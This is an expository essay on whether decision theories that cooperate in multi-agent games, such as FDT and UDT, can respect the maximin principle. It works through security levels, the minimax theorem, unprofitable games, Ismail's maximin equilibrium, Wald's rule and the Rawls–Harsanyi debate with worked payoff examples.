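# Can decision theories that do well in multi-agent games respect the maximin principle?

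## What maximin demands and which decision theories are being tested

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the result depends on things outside the chooser's control. The chooser compares the worst outcome each option could lead to and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on everyone's choices.

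Decision theory studies what a single agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Since the late 2000s several writers have proposed decision theories for agents whose choices others can predict, copy or read in advance, as someone can with a computer program if they have its source code. Agents who follow these theories do well in some games where followers of older theories do badly, mostly because they cooperate. But an agent who cooperates can lose out if its partner does not, and maximin is a rule for limiting such losses. Whether an agent can do well in these games and also respect maximin depends a good deal on what "respecting maximin" means.

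### Payoffs, strategies and the security level

A payoff table lists each player's options and gives a numerical payoff for each player under every combination of options. The payoff represents everything that player cares about in the outcome, including any concern for the other player. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who have no contact each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

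| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so defecting dominates cooperating. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A player can choose at random using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each option. The value of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. This average is meaningful only if payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another, whereas a maximin choice among unmixed options requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best.

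A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, because in every other outcome a player who is cooperating would gain by defecting.

To find a player's security level, ignore what the others want and suppose that they do whatever hurts this player most. The security level is the highest expected payoff the player can still guarantee:

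vᵢ = max over sᵢ of [ min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ]

Here sᵢ is player i's own strategy, possibly mixed, s₋ᵢ represents everyone else's strategies, and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. Player i identifies the most damaging reply to each available strategy, then picks the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. *Maxmin Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, calls this payoff the "maxmin value" or "safety level". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Strictly Competitive Multiagent Scenarios*, by Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, calls the strategies that reach it "security level strategies".

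In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player cooperates with probability q. Her expected payoff is 3q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 2q, against a cooperator and 1 − q against a defector. The second is always smaller, so her worst case is 1 − q, which is highest when q is zero. Her security level is therefore 1, and she can guarantee it only by defecting with certainty.

In this game the maximin choice, the dominant option and the equilibrium coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. They need not coincide, as the stag hunt shows. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, but a hunter who plays her part in it gets nothing if her partner hunts hare. Hunting hare guarantees her 3, so it is the maximin choice. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) objects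 more generally to designing artificial agents by equilibrium analysis, because it gives the agent no guarantee.

### What von Neumann proved

Planning for the worst makes most sense in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An opponent there who looks after its own interests is also doing all the harm it can. Take a game with these payoffs to the row player, which the column player pays:

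| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | −2 |
| A2 | −1 | 0 |

If the row player must commit first and openly to a single row, her best choice is A2, and she loses 1. If the column player must commit first, he picks B2 and she gets 0. The difference of 1 is the value of seeing the other player's move before choosing.

The gap closes when both players can randomize. She can guarantee an expected payoff of −1/3 by playing A1 one time in six and A2 otherwise, which gives her −1/3 against either column. He can stop her from expecting more by playing B1 one time in three and B2 otherwise, which gives her −1/3 from either row.

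John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap disappears in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options once both players may mix. This result, the minimax theorem, states that max min u = min max u. Every such game therefore has a single value, which one player can guarantee on average and the other can stop her from exceeding. Maximin strategies and equilibrium strategies are thus the same in these games, so a player loses nothing by being cautious against a competent opponent. She can also announce her probabilities beforehand without loss, provided that nobody can foresee the outcome of the random device, a condition that matters wherever players predict one another. An opponent who could foresee the outcome would hold the row player above to −1 at best, so mixing would not help her.

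Outside zero-sum games, a player can still guarantee herself her security level, but she no longer has the same reason to expect the worst. The other prisoner, for example, wants a high score for himself and has no interest in hers. Part of the theorem still holds, because in a two-player game her security level is also the lowest expected payoff that an opponent could hold her to if he aimed only to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would do this by defecting.

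### Three demands under one name

The simplest demand is that an agent make the maximin choice, the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent must then defect whatever it believes about the other player, even if it is certain that the other will cooperate.

The security floor is a weaker demand, requiring only that the agent expect at least its security level from the option it chooses. Suppose a player thinks that if she cooperates, the other will cooperate with probability p. She then expects 3p from cooperating, which meets her security level of 1 whenever p is at least 1/3. At p = 2/3 she expects 2, so cooperating satisfies the floor even though it isn't the maximin choice. If the other player is an exact copy of her and must do as she does, she expects 3 from cooperating.

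The expectation here is the agent's own, and she may be wrong. A player who is two-thirds sure of cooperation and meets a defector gets 0. A stronger floor would require at least 1 on average against every conceivable opponent. In a game played once, only defecting guarantees 1, so the stronger floor requires the maximin choice. In a repeated game, a player has more options because she can watch her opponent and fall back on defecting. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* studies programs that learn by playing the same game many times and adjusting a target payoff as they go. One simple program reaches efficient results against itself, given suitable starting conditions. It cannot guarantee a floor of this sort, which that literature usually calls security, against all partners, but a modified version can.

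By contrast, an agent that maximises expected payoff can meet the weaker floor without giving up any expected payoff. It can always choose a strategy that guarantees the security level, so the option with the highest expected payoff must have an expectation at least that high. This holds whatever the agent believes about the others, so long as they cannot foresee its random draws. If such an agent fails to meet the floor, the cause is probably mistaken beliefs or plans that impose losses only after the agent has learned something new.

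The remaining demand applies to agents who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Such an agent keeps several probability models, works out each option's expected payoff under every model, and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. Suppose that, across a player's models, the chance of the other player cooperating ranges from 0.7 to 0.95 if she cooperates and from 0.05 to 0.3 if she defects. Her lowest expected payoff is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 for cooperating and 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 for defecting, so she cooperates. If she adds a model in which the other player always defects, the lowest expected payoffs fall to 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she defects.

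The agent's choice depends on which models are in the set. An agent with a single model maximises expected payoff, and one with every conceivable model makes the maximin choice. The example also assumed that the player may let the other player's chance of cooperating vary with her own choice. If she used the same chance in both rows, she would defect under every model. Decision theorists disagree about whether she is entitled to let it vary.

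### Four decision theories

The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The two players know they reason the same way, but they sit in separate rooms and cannot influence each other.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. The theory grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon added their own versions. When a CDT agent plays against its twin, it treats the twin's choice as already fixed, with some chance p of cooperation. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, which is more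 for any p, so the agent defects. The twin does the same and each gets 1. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes CDT as the modern academic standard and uses this calculation, with slightly different payoffs, to argue against it. The paper objects that identical deterministic agents must act alike, so the agent is wrong to hold its twin's choice fixed while comparing its own options.

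An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in 1965. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Given that I cooperate, my twin almost certainly cooperates too, so cooperating is worth about 3 and defecting about 1. Even if the other player matches the agent's choice only nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Lewis objected that this amounts to managing the news. In a case from Skyrms, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news, although abstaining cannot remove the lesion. Some defenders of EDT have refined the theory so that the agent smokes.

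Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to cooperate with the twin and still smoke. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent that regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given everything that depends on that function. The paper compares this dependence to two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but the answers agree because both compute the same sum. The twin's choice depends on the agent's decision procedure in this way, so the FDT agent compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. A lesion computes nothing, so it does not depend on the decision procedure in this way, and the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out such dependencies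 from observation, and they rank this as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. In worked examples, the dependencies are simply stipulated.

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and then sticks to it. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. He described an algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. It considers all the programs that might describe its world, works out how each would run given each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never discards possibilities because of what it has seen.

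Dai later found a fault in this version, which the LessWrong wiki illustrates with a coin. Someone shows the agent how the coin fell and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently had the coin fallen the other way. An agent that picks each answer separately may settle on $10 because it expects its counterpart to say $10. An agent that picks both answers together, as one policy, always takes the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the repaired rule formally. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

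EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways things could turn out, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f. Find the mapping f* with the highest total. Then, on receiving input X, return f*(X).

### Updateless and reflective

Another of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging, shows the difference that updatelessness makes. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After heads, paying just loses $100. A UDT agent still pays. In the standard version, CDT and EDT agents refuse, even though they would have committed to paying if asked early enough.

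*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes updateless agents, which evaluate whole decision rules without conditioning on what they have observed, from updateful agents, which evaluate individual acts given their observations. Either kind can count causal effects, evidence or logical dependence, and an updateless version of CDT still defects against its twin. Updatelessness makes no difference in a simple payoff table, where nobody sees anything before choosing, so EDT and FDT agents cooperate with a twin because of how they connect the two choices. The paper classes FDT as updateless, which makes FDT similar to UDT, although Dai preferred to work out consequences by something nearer to evidential reasoning than to causal graphs.

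A decision theory is called reflective if its supporters judge it partly by whether an agent following it would choose to keep following it. (The Alignment Forum's *Reflective decision theory* records an occasional older use, for a theory whose followers never regret their acts.) This test has a weaker and a stronger form. An agent passes the weaker one, reflective consistency, if it can approve building a successor like itself. It passes the stronger one, reflective stability as Yudkowsky defines it in *Reflective stability*, if it would build only successors that think like itself in the relevant respect. An agent content with any plan above some threshold is consistent but not stable, because it would approve a copy of itself but might also approve a maximiser.

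CDT agents fail even the weaker test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas involving predictors, but would keep using it in any already under way. They take this as strong evidence against the theory. Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency and call it rational. Others separate the disposition from the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on their behalf that it can be rational to cultivate a beneficial habit even though the act it leads to is irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces the dispute to a prior assumption that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent. He thinks people who choose rationally do end up poorer in some of these cases.

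UDT agents pass almost automatically, because they already act on the policy they would have committed to. Passing is therefore little independent evidence that the policy is good, and the policy can be no better than the agent's initial beliefs.

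## Deciding whether maximin is justified against an opponent

The minimax theorem shows what a maximin strategy guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game, but not that a rational player ought to use one. In the earlier zero-sum game, whose value to the row player is −1/3, suppose the column player uses his own maximin strategy, playing B1 with probability 1/3. The row player then expects −1/3 from A1, from A2 and from any mixture of the two. Her maximin mixture is only one of many best replies, so her confidence that he will play well gives her no reason to pick it over the others. If she instead thinks he will play B1 half the time, she has a reason to choose A1, because she expects 1/2 from it and still only −1/3 from the maximin mixture.

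Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered two arguments for maximin in their 1944 book on game theory. The first is based on caution. The opponent is also reasoning, so a player cannot assign statistical probabilities to his choice as she could to the weather. In the second, she imagines that she moves first and he replies knowing her strategy. She should then clearly pick the strategy with the best worst-case outcome. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who in 1987 called these arguments "suggestive rather than apodictic", meaning that they were not proofs. He thought the second was unworthy of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because a player usually has no good reason to believe that her opponent knows her choice.

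That objection does not hold against an opponent who really can read or predict her strategy. In a zero-sum game, she is then in the position von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined, and she should choose the maximin strategy simply because she can foresee his reply.

### The consistency theorem

Maximin play against ordinary opponents went without a full justification for a long time. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler gave conditions in 1994 under which an agent should rate a zero-sum game by its value, but conceded that they had not shown that rationality implies maximin play. Brandl and Brandt supplied the missing argument by asking how a player's choices in different games should relate to each other. They consider a rule that selects one or more strategies for each player in any two-player zero-sum game, and they require it to satisfy three axioms.

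They call the first consequentialism. If two options give the same payoff against everything the opponent can do, how a player divides probability between them does not matter, and adding duplicates of either player's options changes nothing else. This alone rules out treating the opponent's options as equally likely. Suppose one row pays 0, 2, 2 and another pays 3, 0, 0. The first row has the higher average, but merging the last two columns, which are identical, gives the second row the higher average.

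The consistency axiom requires that if the rule recommends the same pair of strategies in two games, it should still recommend that pair when a coin toss decides which game the players are in and they must choose before seeing the result. The rationality axiom is very mild. It requires only that a player not choose an option when another option gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

Maximin satisfies all three axioms, and Brandl and Brandt prove that any rule satisfying them recommends only maximin strategies. Their proof supposes that such a rule recommends something else. The recommended pair of strategies is then not an equilibrium, so one player, say the row player, could do better against the other's strategy. They duplicate each row she uses in proportion to its probability, so that she plays every copy with equal probability. Shuffling these copies doesn't change her strategy,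 so the rule must recommend it in every shuffled game and, by consistency, in a lottery over all of those games. In the lottery, the shuffled rows have identical payoffs and merge into one. Next, they add enough copies of her better reply to outweigh the other rows she doesn't use, and merge all the unused rows in the same way. They then do the same with the columns. The result is a two-by-two game in which each player picks one option for certain and the row player would gain by switching.

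The earlier game can illustrate the last step. Suppose the rule recommended A2 and B1, although A1 would earn the row player 3 against B1 and A2 loses her 1. Add a copy of B1:

| | B1 | Copy of B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| A2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a coin flip determines whether the last two columns are swapped. Each of those columns then has an average payoff of 0.5 for A1 and −0.5 for A2, and the first column is unchanged. A1 now has a higher payoff in every column. Consistency still requires the rule to recommend A2, which violates the rationality axiom.

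The theorem applies to a player who assumes her opponent has the same properties as she does. The consistency axiom includes this assumption, because it applies only when the recommendations to both players carry over. Brandl and Brandt also consider a stronger version that applies to one player alone, and show that no rule can satisfy it together with the other two axioms. In their example, the row player's maximin strategy in each of two games is to play the top row a third of the time. If a coin toss decides which game is played, her payoff averages 2 from the top row and 1 from the bottom row whatever her opponent does, so she should always play the top row. The theorem is therefore a good reason for two players who reason alike to play maximin, but it doesn't rule out exploiting an opponent whom a player believes to be making mistakes.

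Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler raised a different worry in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). In *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), Ismail retells one of their examples, a zero-sum game in which L pays the row player 0 or 2 and R pays her 3 or 1, depending on the column player's choice. Tossing a fair coin between L and R guarantees her 1.5 on average. But suppose the coin lands on L and nothing binds her to obey it. L now guarantees 0 and R guarantees 1, so a player who applies maximin again at this point plays R. Even in a zero-sum game, the mixed strategy guarantees her 1.5 on average only if she follows the coin.

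### Unprofitable games

Outside zero-sum games, the best-known case for maximin comes from games like this one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. In it, each player randomizes to make the other indifferent. If player 1 plays Row 1 with probability p, player 2 expects 4 − 3p from Column 1 and 2p from Column 2, which are equal at p = 4/5. If player 2 plays Column 1 with probability q, player 1 expects 3q from Row 1 and 2 − q from Row 2, which are equal at q = 1/2. At this equilibrium, player 1 expects 3/2 and player 2 expects 8/5.

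To find her maximin strategy, player 1 ignores player 2's payoffs and makes her own expected payoff the same in both columns. It is 1 + 2p in Column 1 and 2 − 2p in Column 2, so she sets p = 1/4 and guarantees herself 3/2. Player 2 guarantees himself 8/5 in the same way by setting q = 2/5. Each player's maximin strategy therefore guarantees exactly their equilibrium payoff.

John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable. In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966), he sought a theory that would give a definite solution to every kind of game, and he held that rational players should use their maximin strategies in unprofitable ones. This is attractive because player 1's equilibrium strategy is risky. In equilibrium player 2 is indifferent between his columns, so he would lose nothing by choosing Column 2 every time. Player 1's equilibrium strategy would then bring her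 only 0.4, while her maximin strategy would still bring 1.5. She would gain if he favored Column 1, against which her equilibrium strategy earns 2.6, but she has no particular reason to expect that. Player 2's risk is smaller, because his equilibrium strategy never brings him less than 1.5.

Aumann and Maschler also discussed a game of this type. Ismail reports that they did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. Aumann had taken a firmer view by 1985. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) quotes him as finding it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

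One objection is that if this argument convinces player 1, she should expect it to convince player 2 as well, and then maximin is no longer her best choice. Against his maximin strategy, Row 2 earns her 1.6 rather than 1.5. He has much more to gain, because Column 1 earns him 3.25 rather than 1.6 against her maximin strategy. If both reason this way, they play Row 2 and Column 1, where he gets 4 and she gets 1, less than she could have guaranteed. Expecting this, she would move to Row 1, he would answer with Column 2, she would return to Row 2, and so on. The cycle stops only at the equilibrium, where each player is merely indifferent.

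Brandl and Brandt's axioms support the reply. When they extend the axioms beyond zero-sum games, any pair of recommended strategies must be an equilibrium, and they show that recommending maximin to both players in Aumann and Maschler's game violates consistency. It violates consistency in this game too. Suppose we split Row 2 into three copies, so that player 1's maximin strategy plays each of the four rows with equal probability, and then shuffle the rows at random. Column 1 now has an expected payoff of 3.25 for player 2, and Column 2 has one of 0.5, whichever row player 1 picks. But player 2's original maximin strategy still plays Column 2 with probability 3/5.

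This does not quite refute Harsanyi, since the axioms assume a single rule for both players, and player 1 may doubt that her opponent follows any such rule. Whether maximin is justified then depends on how definite her beliefs are. Suppose she assigns a precise probability q to Column 1. Row 1 is worth more than 1.5 to her if q is above 1/2, and Row 2 is if q is below it, so maximin does worse than the better row unless q is exactly 1/2, when they tie. But if she can say only that q is between 0.3 and 0.7, every other strategy has an expected payoff below 1.5 for some q in that range, so maximin has the highest worst-case expected payoff. Harsanyi's recommendation seems to require this kind of uncertainty, which a player does not have merely because the game is unprofitable.

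Actual behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither maximin nor equilibrium accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, analysed a class of three-by-three games mathematically and found that neither the unmixed equilibrium nor the unmixed maximin strategy was stable under the learning and evolutionary processes they studied. People may be playing badly, but practice evidently does not reliably push them towards maximin.

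Maximin has practical advantages, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven list before comparing maximin players with equilibrium players. To find her maximin strategy, a player needs to know only her own payoffs. She can compute it efficiently, whereas nobody has a fast general method for finding mixed equilibria. She also doesn't need to worry about which of several maximin strategies her opponent will choose, while two players who aim at different equilibria can both end up below their security levels.

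### When interests overlap

The case for maximin in unprofitable games depends on the security level being as high as the equilibrium payoff. Ismail shows that this can easily change. Suppose each player in the game above has a third option, walking out. It gives the player who uses it 0, and gives the other player −0.1 unless they walk out too. A player who expects about 1.5 from playing on would not use it. But player 1 can no longer guarantee herself 1.5, because all her old strategies give her −0.1 if player 2 walks out. Her maximin choice is now to walk out and take 0. The old equilibrium remains, since either player would do worse by deviating from it.

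A maximin player treats every game as though it were zero-sum. When interests overlap, the move that hurts her most may hurt her opponent as well, and she gives up payoffs to insure against something he has no wish to do. *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a game in which two players could have had a million pounds each and the maximin value is zero. (The equilibrium there pays zero as well, so equilibrium reasoning is no automatic cure.)

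Ismail's maximin equilibrium is an attempt to keep the caution and drop the assumption of malice. Imagine that the players have made a non-binding agreement x, which assigns a strategy to each of them. Player i asks how badly she could fare by keeping to it, but counts only deviations that would benefit the other player:

vᵢ(x) = min{ uᵢ(x), inf over x′ⱼ in Bⱼ(x) of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) }

Here Bⱼ(x) is the set of strategies that would pay player j more than x does while player i keeps to the agreement, and "inf" is the lowest payoff these deviations could leave her with or approach. The result is the agreement's value to her. An agreement is a maximin equilibrium if no other agreement raises the value for one player without lowering it for the other. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, revises the idea under the name "optimin criterion" and sums up the assumption as a rule against harming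 yourself to harm others. The definition also covers spiteful opponents, because their payoffs already include any pleasure they take in her losses.

Ismail proves that every finite game has a maximin equilibrium in pure strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, a maximin equilibrium is a pair of maximin strategies, because anything that benefits one player harms the other. No Nash equilibrium is better for both players than a maximin equilibrium.

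In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if their numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Naming 2 is both the maximin choice and the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that both agree to name 100. A player can gain only by switching to 99, which earns that player 101 and leaves the other with 97, so the agreement has a value of 97 to each. No other agreement has a higher value, so this is the maximin equilibrium. If the bonus and penalty rise from 2 to 50, the maximin equilibrium is for both to name 2. Ismail points out that experiments show a similar pattern. In one by Goeree and Holt, about 80% of subjects named the lowest number when the reward was large, and about as many named the highest when it was small.

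Still, the concept is better as a description of prudent agreements than as advice to a player choosing independently. Naming 99 never pays less than naming 100 and sometimes pays more, so it is odd to recommend 100 to someone whose partner cannot see her choice. In the stag hunt, the maximin equilibrium is to hunt stag together, because a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. But the usual worry is that a partner will hunt hare because he is afraid of hunting stag alone. Ismail's calculation leaves this fear out, because it counts only deviations that raise a player's payoff when everyone else keeps the agreement. To use the concept, a player must also know her opponent's payoffs, which plain maximin does not require.

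The concept does not justify Harsanyi's recommendation either. In the unprofitable game, the pair of maximin strategies has values of 1.5 for player 1 and 1.6 for player 2. If player 1 keeps her maximin strategy but player 2 plays each of his two columns with probability one half, her value stays at 1.5 and his rises to 1.875. He takes on no risk from her by doing this, because she would gain nothing by changing her strategy.

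In the prisoner's dilemma, Ismail's caution leads back to defection. If both players agree to cooperate, each could gain by defecting and leave the other with 0, so the agreement has a value of 0 to each. Mutual defection has a value of 1 to each and is the only maximin equilibrium. But this calculation holds one player's choice fixed while the other deviates, and an exact copy cannot deviate alone. An EDT or FDT agent facing its twin could reasonably rule out that deviation as impossible, and mutual cooperation would then have a value of 3 to each.

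## Deciding whether maximin is justified when probabilities are unknown

A player who knows her opponent's payoffs can check whether he has any reason to hurt her. When the result depends on the weather or a disease instead, no opponent gains from her losses, so the arguments about zero-sum opponents no longer apply. If she also has no basis for assigning probabilities, decision theorists say that she faces a choice under ignorance. They write the choice as a payoff table whose columns are possible states of the world, and sometimes call it a game against nature.

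### Wald's rule for statisticians

The statistician Abraham Wald applied worst-case reasoning to choices with unknown probabilities in the 1940s. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes his starting point, in which a planner sees data that may be informative about an unknown state of nature and then must choose an action whose value depends on that state. The planner compares procedures that specify what to do after every possible result. A procedure's risk in a given state is its average loss if that state is the true one. Wald's minimax rule picks the procedure whose highest risk across states is lowest, which is maximin applied to losses.

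Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient after a test that is right 80% of the time. Leaving an ill patient untreated costs 10, and treating a healthy one costs 5. The risks are:

| Procedure | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Always treat | 0 | 5 |
| Follow the test | 2 | 1 |
| Follow the test, but treat one negative in six | 1.67 | 1.67 |

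The last procedure, which picks the extra patients at random, is the minimax choice. It guarantees the doctor an average loss of 1.67, however common the disease is. But if one patient in a thousand has the disease, never treating anyone does far better, with an average loss of only 0.01 per patient. A doctor who knew the disease was that rare would be foolish to use the minimax procedure, so its appeal depends on her not knowing.

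### What the axioms require

We can also judge a rule for choosing under ignorance by the principles someone must accept to follow it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, consider an agent that knows only that the world is in one of several states. Its policy assigns an action to every such set of states. They call a policy closed under unions if, whenever it assigns the same action to two sets, it also assigns that action to their union. For example, if an agent with such a policy brings coffee when it knows only that the weather is cold or warm, and also when it knows only that the weather is warm or hot, it must bring coffee when the weather could be any of the three.

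Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if an agent has only two actions and meets this condition, one can always assign a utility to each action in each state so that the agent's choices are exactly those of maximin. With more actions, they consider an agent that ranks all of them given each set of states, and they add a condition resembling transitivity. Suppose someone dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in rain, and skiing in rain more than walking in snow. If she doesn't know whether it will be warm or snowing, she should prefer walking to jogging. The theorem also has a practical use, because maximin is a compact way to store a policy. With twenty states and two actions, an explicit policy needs over a million entries, while the maximin version needs forty utilities.

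Closure under unions is harder to accept than the coffee example suggests. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was Swiss or American, and also if he knew it was Swiss or French. The condition then requires him to eat it when it could be any of the three. Suppose Swiss chocolate is worth 3 to him, the others are worth −2, and he thinks all three are equally likely. Eating the bar is worth 0.5 on average in each of the first two cases but −0.33 in the last. Someone who weighs possibilities by their probability may therefore refuse the bar when the number of bad possibilities grows, but closure under unions doesn't allow this.

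In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared maximin with several other rules for choosing without known probabilities, using the axioms each satisfies. One rule treats all states as equally likely. Another, maximax, picks the option whose best outcome is best. A third minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between an option's outcome in a state and the best outcome available in that state. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had characterised another rule before Milnor's paper appeared, using axioms he took from Chernoff. Hurwicz's rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, so maximin is the case where the best outcome has no weight.

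All these rules ignore how the states are labelled, and none prefers an option that pays less in every state of a finite table. They differ on other axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into identical copies changes nothing | Equal probabilities |
| Convexity | Mixing two equally good options is never worse than taking one of them | Maximax |
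| Row adjunction | A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Maximin |

Column duplication matches part of Brandl and Brandt's consequentialism axiom, which ruled out equal probabilities in zero-sum games for the same reason. Maximin satisfies column duplication, which is an advantage when the chooser has no natural way to divide up the possibilities.

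Maximin has its own trouble with column linearity. Option A pays 1 in both states and option B pays 0 or 10:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, with 10 added in state 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B, with 10 added in state 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin favours A at first and B after 10 is added in state 1. The chooser gets that 10 whichever option she takes, so it is hard to see how it could give her a reason to switch. In both tables, B gives her 1 less than A in state 1 and 9 more in state 2. A defender can reply that she cares about how badly off she might end up, and that the addition changes which option has the worse possible outcome. B could leave her with nothing before the addition, but afterwards only A can leave her with less than 10. This explains the switch only to someone who already accepts that the lowest payoff matters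 more than the differences between options.

Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, extend the axioms for maximin to problems with infinitely many options or states, and find that maximin can then fail to rule out plainly inferior options. Suppose one option pays 1/n in state n, for every positive whole number n, and another always pays twice as much. Both can pay amounts arbitrarily close to zero, so maximin treats them as equal. Mosquera and colleagues accept this because they think cautious choice is about avoiding disasters, not finding the best option. They replace the usual ban on dominated options with a weaker axiom, under which a rule that selects an option must also select any option that dominates it. A cautious person could break such ties in favour of the better option, so the ties are probably not a serious objection to caution itself.

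### Rawls, Harsanyi and the flight to Chicago

The best-known use of maximin under ignorance is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or social position. He calls this the original position and argues that people in it would use maximin. They would then judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fare, which leads to his difference principle.

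Although Harsanyi had recommended maximin for unprofitable games, he rejected it here. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone in New York who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of the New York job is a poor job, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death, so maximin requires her to stay in New York however safe the flight is. Suppose we rate the poor job at 5, the excellent one at 10 and death at minus a million. Someone who maximises expected payoff would then fly if the chance of a crash was below about one in 200,000. Harsanyi thinks it irrational to let a remote possibility settle the matter no matter how small its probability. (His example assumes that she runs no risk of dying in New York.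 If she could die in either city, maximin would rank the two jobs equally, which is hardly better advice.)

Rawls could reply that he never proposed maximin for choices like this one. According to Hubin's *Minimizing Maximin* (1980), Rawls bases his argument for maximin on three features of the original position: the parties do not know the relevant probabilities, they care little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and other rules could lead to institutions that people would find intolerable. The flight example lacks at least the first two, since the traveller has a good idea of how often planes crash and cares a great deal about the better job. It therefore does not refute Rawls by itself. The remaining questions are whether his conditions hold in the original position, and whether they support maximin when they do.

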